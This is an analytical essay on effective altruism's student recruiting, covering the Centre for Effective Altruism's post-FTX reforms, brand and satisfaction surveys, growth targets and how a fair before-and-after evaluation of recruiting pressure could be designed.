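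Paul Edwards and Steve Luby, who taught a class on human extinction at Stanford, were not complete outsiders, since they had received more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy to start the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Edwards thought the movement's online forums had created "a kind of alternate universe" that cut out academic experts. He still considered climate change a bigger threat than rogue AI, but ChatGPT and the models that followed had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety. Luby seemed to find the arguments more persuasive than Edwards did, and said nobody needs to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns.

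Both men could take AI safety more seriously without liking its promoters any better. Edwards also seemed pleased that neither students nor outside experts would teach a new Stanford course on alignment. If the two had been surveyed only about AI safety, their answers would have shown some success for the recruiters, but their answers about EA might well have shown a failure.

Other public criticism that year was about ideas and influence, and an organizer could follow all of CEA's guidance without addressing it. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, told the reporter that the conversation had been "hijacked", and other ethicists complained that talk of extinction distracted people from harms such as racist lending algorithms. The investor Marc Andreessen objected that the same talk would slow down technology. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) accuses a powerful tech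 elite of boosting "doomsaying" and calls EA "radical".

### The EA name

Some people who share the movement's ideas avoid its name. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) writes that people who have been involved for years often call themselves "EA-adjacent" or have dropped the label. hbesceli, who spent five years on CEA's groups team and returned in 2025 as a manager of its grant fund, adds that many past leaders no longer seem to support EA and that some actively disavow it.

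According to hbesceli, the usual explanation for why people hide the effective altruism label is that it makes others think less of them. hbesceli accepts that this is part of the reason, but thinks that many of them also feel that the community no longer reflects their values. Only the first explanation offers much evidence of what outsiders think, and that evidence is indirect, because people who hide the label are guessing at others' opinions. The essay doesn't say how many people do this.

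The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) kept its name in its 2025–26 strategy, after its board had been open to other directions, and made improving the EA brand one of its goals. A year later, CEA admitted in *Building sustainable momentum* that this work had "not yet translated into impactful outcomes" beyond the community, though it saw signs that the brand had stabilized for other reasons. The admission is fairly credible because CEA had a clear incentive to take credit for the stabilization.

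hbesceli objects that FTX damaged trust as well as the brand. Parts of EA's leadership had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried, so some people had good reason to trust the movement less, and better publicity wouldn't change that. The same distinction applies to campus groups. A student who believes a false rumour that EA will take her future income needs better information, but a student whose objections an organizer ignored has learned something true about the group.

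At the beginning of 2025, a journalist told CEA's leadership that they wanted to write that EA wasn't dead, but that they lacked the data to support the claim. CEA says it now has the data, citing growth in its programmes. Those figures could support an article about size, but they don't measure whether students who turned the programmes down thought they had been treated fairly. CEA has also researched how people see the EA brand, and a reader of *Revamped effectivealtruism.org* asked whether CEA planned to publish that research.

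Changing a name can improve ratings without any change in behaviour. *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* describes a Rethink Priorities test in which "AI safety" received an average liking score of 6.00 and "longtermism" 4.75. With that difference, about 78% of people would be expected to rate "AI safety" higher. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" scored 5.95, so people would be about equally likely to prefer it or "AI safety". Participants did not have to meet an organizer. Students might say they liked a longtermist student group better after it renamed itself an AI safety group, even if it kept all its old habits.

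### Causes other than recruiting

Most people now hear about AI from companies and the news long before they hear from a campus group. Between the two waves of Pulse, awareness of OpenAI rose by seven points to 62%, while only about 1% of Americans knew of 80,000 Hours. Rethink Priorities lists OpenAI among its "EA-related" organizations because of the movement's links to AI safety, though it says this doesn't imply any official connection. A student who doesn't distinguish between OpenAI, AI safety and EA may judge the local group by OpenAI's recent actions.

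News can help the groups too. In spring 2023 Mukobi e-mailed Stanford's students about an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, signed by Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI. After Geoffrey Hinton, another founder, left Google that May to warn about the technology, Mukobi heard students discussing AI safety in the halls of the computer science building. His group had been trying to start such conversations for a year, so it is hard to say how much Hinton's warning contributed.

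A larger example came in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It shows that concern about the pace of AI has spread well beyond the people who used to hand out leaflets about it. Some signatories may have first heard about the subject in a student group, others may have become worried through their own work, and some may have avoided such a group for years because they thought it was a cult. The letter doesn't show which of these is most common, since people signed it to express a view about AI.

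News that many people inside AI companies are worried could also affect any later survey, because a student who hears it may decide that the campus group was sensible all along. If her opinion of the group improved between spring and autumn 2026, an organizer who had introduced better training that summer might take credit for the change.

### A fair before-and-after comparison

A fair comparison would need to survey students from the same campuses at two points in time, and include both groups that had reformed and groups that hadn't. For example, the survey could ask students to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they trust local organizers to tell them about opposing evidence.

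| Groups | Before the reform | After the reform | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformed | 3.8 | 4.6 | +0.8 |
| Unreformed | 3.9 | 4.5 | +0.6 |

Trust rose by 0.8 points in the groups that reformed. It also rose by 0.6 points in the groups that changed nothing, perhaps because AI was in the news, so the best estimate of the reform's effect is 0.2 points. This estimate assumes that trust would have risen equally in both sets of groups without the reform. That may be wrong if conscientious organizers are the first to adopt new rules, because their groups might have been improving anyway.

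Finding unreformed groups would also be difficult, since any organizer could have read CEA's advice online. The team would have to check what each group does, for example whether it asks before taking notes on people, publishes its syllabus, and contacts participants who disagreed as often as those who agreed. It would also help to include dozens of campuses, since student organizers graduate and a group may seem friendlier after two years because a charming person now runs it.

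Several other causes could be separated from recruiting if the team planned for them.

| Cause | How it could mislead | What the team could do |
|---|---|---|
| FTX | Opinion of EA falls, then recovers as people forget | Ask whether students have heard of FTX, after all the other questions |
| Fame of chatbots | AI safety groups seem more sensible everywhere | Include campuses with no group |
| Political attacks | Opinion falls mainly in one party | Compare changes within each party |
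| Conduct of AI companies | Students blame or credit the groups for it | Ask about the companies separately |
| A new name | The group seems better liked | Ask about the organizers as well as the name |

The team would need to survey a very large number of students. The trial proposed for researchers needed about 75 people per group to detect a half-point difference in trust. Comparing two changes involves four sets of answers, which doubles the number needed in each set to about 150. If 4.1% of students can clearly explain EA, as at leading universities in 2022, the team would need nearly 3,700 responses per set to find 150 who can, or almost 15,000 in total. The total would be higher if some of the students who can explain EA have never met an organizer.

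It would be far cheaper to start with the groups' own lists of people who signed up at a stall, came once or began a fellowship. The groups could forward the survey invitation, so that the survey team never saw the names. The lists would include many people who left, but not those who stayed away because of what they had heard about the groups, so the team would still need a smaller random sample of all students.

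Everyone on the lists should get the same invitation and payment, whether they stayed for two years or walked out of the first talk. For courses, the team should also include applicants whom the organizers rejected, since a group can make its members happier by admitting only people who already agree. Someone outside the movement should ask the questions. Asking "Did you feel free to disagree?" and "Did anyone keep contacting you after you had lost interest?" would be more useful than asking people again to rate the words "effective altruism".

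No one can now collect the missing answers from spring 2022. Former students could describe how organizers treated them then, but four years of news about FTX and AI may have changed their memories. Before the next reform, a survey team could question students in advance. If more groups applied for new training than CEA or Kairos could take, a lottery could decide which groups went first, and the survey team could compare them with the groups still waiting.

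## How the recruiters judge their own reforms

The surveys of outsiders did not cover how recruiters had treated them, but the recruiting organizations collected many figures about themselves. CEA's university groups team published reviews of its work in 2023 and 2024, as well as a plan for ten leading universities.

### What the university team counted

In 2023 the team ran one training scheme for organizers of new groups and another for organizers of existing ones. CEA (2023) asked participants how likely they were to recommend their scheme. At the end of the spring round, the average was 8.94 out of 10 in the scheme for new groups and 7.29 in the scheme for existing groups. But only about half of the participants gave a rating (19 of 33 in the first scheme and 34 of 70 in the second).

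CEA reported higher scores that autumn, but it had asked earlier in the semester. In the scheme for existing groups, the average rose from 7.97 in the middle of the spring semester to 8.84 in the third week of the autumn semester. The spring average had fallen to 7.29 by the end of the round, so part of the improvement may come from asking before people grew tired or disappointed. CEA used the score mainly to track satisfaction and compare programmes over time, and didn't consider it the best measure of value.

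The team also recorded what people did afterwards, such as taking career advice from 80,000 Hours, pledging to give away part of their income, or interviewing at an EA organization. It thought that even a small share of respondents making pledges or taking advice calls might justify the cost of the schemes, but admitted it was hard to know what those people would have done otherwise.

The second review, *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024), describes more evaluation work, equal to about 0.3 of a full-time job. It reports an average rating of 8.9 for a January 2024 retreat for 37 organizers, and 9.5 for building motivation and connections. It lists an "accelerated" pledge to give away 10% of income among its successes, whereas Dave's complaint was that a retreat had accelerated his beliefs about AI safety.

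All the ratings in the two reviews come from organizers and other participants in CEA's own programmes and events. Neither review includes the opinion of a student who left a group, or any measure of pressure, such as whether newcomers felt free to disagree.

CEA also wrote in 2023 that it had raised its standard for organizers. This is close to what critics wanted, but CEA said it did so because funding was short, and the overall acceptance rate barely changed.

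| Round | Applications | Organizers accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 130 | 103 | 79% |
| Autumn 2023 | 147 | 111 | 76% |
| Spring 2024 | 123 | 98 | 80% |
| Autumn 2024 | 128 | 97 | 76% |

CEA could have raised its standard while the acceptance rate held steady if the applicants had improved. In the scheme for new groups, where organizers have the least experience, the acceptance rate did fall between the two rounds of 2023, from 61% to 51%. But the scheme for existing groups ended up with 68 participants from 62 applications that autumn, so CEA may have moved some applicants there instead of rejecting them.

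### Ten pilot universities

In July 2024 the team began giving extra support to 15 organizers at ten universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. The organizers got mentors earlier than others did, and a planning retreat in Boston. Their average motivation for community building rose from 7.2 to 8.4 out of 10 at the retreat, and by September they rated the programme 9.6.

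Besides its goal of eight highly engaged members a year for each group, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) wanted at least 50 students a year to complete an introductory fellowship and 15 to 20 members to attend EA conferences by 2026–27. It wanted the groups to match or exceed Stanford's group as it was in 2020. According to Jeyapragasan, Stanford's fellowship produced one to three highly engaged organizers a quarter, or three to nine over three quarters. Eight a year is clearly ambitious by comparison, although the two counts aren't quite the same.

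CEA also wanted at least two groups to become models of good reasoning as well as community building, but didn't explain how it would recognize one. In a footnote to this goal, CEA says that organizers had sometimes been too zealous in the past, and adds, "We are just pretty far from that world right now." It gives no evidence for this, though it may be right, since groups had shrunk after FTX and many organizers were probably more cautious. But McCurdy, who co-wrote the plan, had warned a few months earlier that organizers may never hear about the people they put off. If so, CEA couldn't judge how much organizers had changed by looking at the people who stayed.

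The pilot groups then grew quickly, according to counts the Centre for Effective Altruism published in February 2026. It also published approximate figures for the other groups it supports.

| | Pilot groups, 2024 | Pilot groups, 2025 | Other groups, 2024 | Other groups, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came to an introductory event | 205 | 638 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Finished an introductory fellowship | 113 | 235 | 650 | 700 |
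| Highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | 200 | 275 |

If the pilot still had ten groups in 2025, each had about eight highly engaged members on average, though some may not have been new that year. The table also shows how many people CEA could have asked whether something had put them off. In 2025 at least 403 people came to a pilot group's introductory event and didn't finish a fellowship that year, and the other groups had about 800 more. Most of them probably had no complaint and were just busy or not very interested. But if only 10% of those 1,200 people had replied, CEA would have had 120 answers, more than the number of organizers who rated the schemes in spring 2023. Some of the answers would have been from Columbia, where Dave had described the problem in detail.

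### Members' satisfaction

Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, which covers far more people than CEA's reviews. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) found that satisfaction with the community was still high, though slightly lower after FTX collapsed, and that 84.1% of respondents expected to be involved in three years' time. Satisfaction was higher among highly engaged people and among those who prioritized longtermist causes over causes with nearer-term benefits.

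Rethink Priorities asked people to rate the community again between December 2023 and January 2024. Its *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* reports an average of about 6.8 out of 10. One reader thought this was low for a community that people had chosen to join, and noted that fewer than 40% had given it 8 or more.

In the latest edition, from 2024, overall satisfaction had stayed stable. People who had joined earlier were less satisfied than those who joined later, but about as likely to expect to stay. People who gave EA movement building a higher priority were more likely to expect to stay, so recruiters may be among the most contented members.

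None of this shows that recruiting had become gentler. A community's average satisfaction can rise because unhappy members leave. If 100 members rate it 7 on average, and ten who rate it 3 leave, the average rises to 7.4, though nobody is happier. The lower satisfaction of longer-standing members is more telling, because many of the unhappiest people who joined when they did had probably already left.

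### From caution back to enthusiasm

When McCurdy published her talk about Zack, Otis and Enid in spring 2024, she added in a note that she had once encouraged students to become organizers almost by default, then grown much more worried about the risks. She now thought she had "probably over-updated on the risks and concerns". This had made her less openly enthusiastic about the value of organizing over the previous year, and she called that lack of enthusiasm a mistake.

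She didn't take back her warnings, which fill most of the text, but she regretted not encouraging organizing more strongly. Too much caution does do harm if it keeps good groups from starting. But she had only anecdotes, and no new evidence that groups were putting off fewer people. The reformers hadn't measured the harm when they became more cautious, and they still hadn't when they became less so.

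In the undated slides for a later talk, *Rekindling the Fire*, McCurdy makes a much more confident case for organizing. The slides address three objections: that the EA brand is ruined, that organizers risk their own reputation, and that the work does little for their careers. McCurdy answers the first by noting that only about 2% of people know what EA is, so the brand "isn't dead—it's just beginning". All three objections matter to a student deciding whether to organize, but none is about how organizers treat newcomers, although McCurdy may have discussed that without putting it on a slide. The slides also include reasons not to take the job, such as needing to learn more about EA first. Near the end, McCurdy quotes Ryan Kidd of MATS, the research fellowship, who thinks EA should "inform and empower" people instead of recruiting them for particular causes.

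CEA as a whole made a similar change. In *Stewardship*, its chief executive, Zach, said that CEA had deliberately not tried to grow the movement in 2024, and that growth would be the "cornerstone" of its strategy for 2025 and 2026. CEA would set goals for the number of people at each stage of involvement. Zach ruled out pursuing growth regardless of the consequences and was wary of chasing numbers for their own sake. He also listed bad experiences among newcomers as a risk.

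For 2025, CEA aimed for growth of 7.5–10% at each stage, well below the roughly 40% a year it had once sought in highly engaged members. Actual growth was 20–25%. The number of highly engaged members in the student groups it supports rose by about half, from roughly 236 to 359, partly because CEA was supporting more groups.

The Centre for Effective Altruism thought that growth had probably received more of its attention in 2025 than any other part of its strategy. It said this was partly because most of its existing programmes already served that aim. For 2026 it lowered its growth target to 10–15% so that it could prepare for much more ambitious goals from 2027.

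### Whether the targets bring back the old incentive

A funder's targets can affect the career advice students get, as hbesceli describes in an essay published on 28 May 2026, two months after leaving CEA for the second time. From 2018 to 2021, hbesceli ran CEA's grants for local groups, and the main test for further funding was whether a group could show cases of members who had gone on to potentially impactful jobs. Organizers often gave those same members career advice, and hbesceli now thinks the test was a mistake. An organizer could hardly stay open-minded about a member's career if the next grant depended on it, just as a student would be wise to distrust a guidance counsellor whose job depended on which careers students chose.

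This explains the pressure without assuming any organizer was a zealot. But it shows only that the incentive existed, and hbesceli finds it hard to tell exactly what effect the incentive had.

The essay also argues that EA increasingly steers people along "established paths to impact" instead of asking openly how they can do the most good. In hbesceli's view, growth makes this worse because a group can engage people who already share its outlook much more easily than people with reservations. Someone who accepts the principles but rejects the usual conclusions, or who dislikes putting numbers on everything, seems less "aligned", feels less at home and drifts away. Hawking made the same argument four years earlier, but this time it comes from someone inside CEA. The evidence that EA as a whole is becoming more ideological is thin, and includes a 2022 Twitter poll and hbesceli's impressions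 of friends.

CEA replied on 8 June. McCurdy, who now leads its work on growth, wrote that EA's openness matters, but that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". CEA uses its measures to check whether people are acting, and she agreed that every measure has drawbacks and can become a goal in itself. She asked readers for any evidence that CEA was harming the community's health. That was fair, but CEA has the sign-up lists, so it could find out much more easily than its readers. She said she couldn't answer every point, and she didn't discuss how a target might affect career advice.

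Other readers of hbesceli defended the targets more directly. One in Switzerland said the groups there still ask newcomers to set their own priorities. This reader compared organizers to science teachers, who can explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet, encourage students to question it, and still hope that some will become climate scientists. When somebody asked whether EA's conclusions were as certain as biology, the reader suggested economics as a closer comparison. The analogy has another weakness, because schools don't usually judge chemistry teachers by how many pupils become chemists.

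Richard Ngo, who designed BlueDot's 2022 curriculum, thought the essay had missed the risk that the rest of EA could end up mainly as a recruiting pipeline for the AI company Anthropic. He saw this as another reason not to judge student groups by the jobs their members get. Another commenter replied that Anthropic accounts for a tiny share of the jobs 80,000 Hours recommends.

A communications professional objected to the essay's suggestion that EA inform people instead of persuading them. He saw no point in starting with an accurate picture of EA, "warts and all", because newcomers want to know whether EA can help them have an impact. He may well be right about what attracts people, but his approach would probably stop working if an organizer explained it to a newcomer.

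The incentive is probably weaker for most student organizers than it was in 2021. CEA no longer pays them, and a group that misses a target can lose only a small budget for snacks and other expenses. When CEA announced the growth strategy, Jessica McCurdy told organizers not to change their plans because of it, and warned that groups can defeat their own purpose by trying to grow too much.

The pressure is more likely to return at the pilot universities, where each group has targets and a mentor who knows them. An organizer who has six highly engaged members in March and a target of eight may be tempted to push two hesitant students to commit. CEA tells organizers not to pursue the targets naively, but whether those students are pressured still depends on the organizer's judgment.

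The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also plans to focus in 2027 on people who make a significant contribution, such as by changing careers. According to hbesceli, career targets are more distorting than targets for attendance or engagement. CEA counts people as making a significant contribution if they took part in its programmes in the previous three years and now hold a high-impact job, according to LinkedIn. A student who thinks hard for a year and chooses a job that CEA doesn't recognize as high-impact isn't counted. CEA says the measure is unfinished and misses donations and less obvious kinds of impact.

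### Testing the self-image explanation

According to the self-image explanation, the reforms mainly changed how recruiters see themselves. If so, recruiters would adopt new vocabulary but judge success much as before and collect no evidence from the people they put off.

The recruiters' vocabulary has changed. In 2021 Jeyapragasan told organizers to "advertise aggressively", while CEA now writes of "truth-seeking", "scout mindset" and "principles-first" groups. Some of the new terms also reflect actual decisions. CEA handed its support for AI safety groups to Kairos partly to remain "principles-first", which meant giving up influence over a fast-growing set of groups.

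The groups' measures of success have changed less than their recruiting methods. CEA still counts highly engaged members and now also looks up people's jobs, much as its grant-makers once collected success stories. It has added some safeguards, and says it has kept its admission standards and held back programmes that weren't ready to expand. But it judges the quality of its events by the impactful actions that attendees report, so an organizer who pushed people into such actions would still score well.

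The third prediction fits best. CEA's reviews and growth reports include no responses from students who walked away, though its staff have repeatedly said that losing these students is the hardest problem to see.

However, recruiters who had sincerely reformed might look much the same. A small team with a third of one person's time for evaluation might change its conduct but never survey the people who had left. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of finding no such survey is 90% if the reforms were mostly about self-image and 70% if they were real. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should then give the self-image explanation only about a 56% chance. The missing survey would be strong evidence only if a reformed organization would very probably have done one.

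Changes that required the recruiters to give up money or members are more informative, because nobody needs to make such sacrifices to feel better about their conduct. The recruiters made several changes of this kind, but often gave reasons unrelated to pressure tactics.

| Change | Reason given | Likely effect on newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| CEA raised its standard for organizers, 2023 | Less funding | Fewer organizers who can't discuss objections |
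| CEA suspended stipends for new groups, late 2023 | The money could do more elsewhere | Organizers have less to gain from recruiting |
| Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduates, 2024 | Partly other students' dislike of the pay | The same, in more groups |
| CEA spun off its AI safety support, 2024 | Demand, and a focus on EA principles | Students know the subject before they join |
| CEA dropped its regular organizer retreat, 2024 | Other work suited its aims better | Little, since it was for organizers |

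CEA Groups Team left open the possibility of running the retreat again in the summer, so the last change may not last.

The first three changes are evidence that the reforms weren't only about self-image. A student whose organizer is unpaid and has passed an interview on the main counterarguments is probably better off than one who met Dave in his first year as an organizer, whatever CEA's reasons were. The interview is more than a change of wording, since about a quarter of lead organizers haven't passed it, though it could favour applicants who know the standard replies over those who listen well.

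How long the changes last will depend more on why they were made. CEA raised its standard for organizers when money was short, and it plans to grow much faster from 2027. If it has more groups than qualified organizers, it will have to either accept as organizers keen students who can't yet answer a sceptic or miss its growth target.
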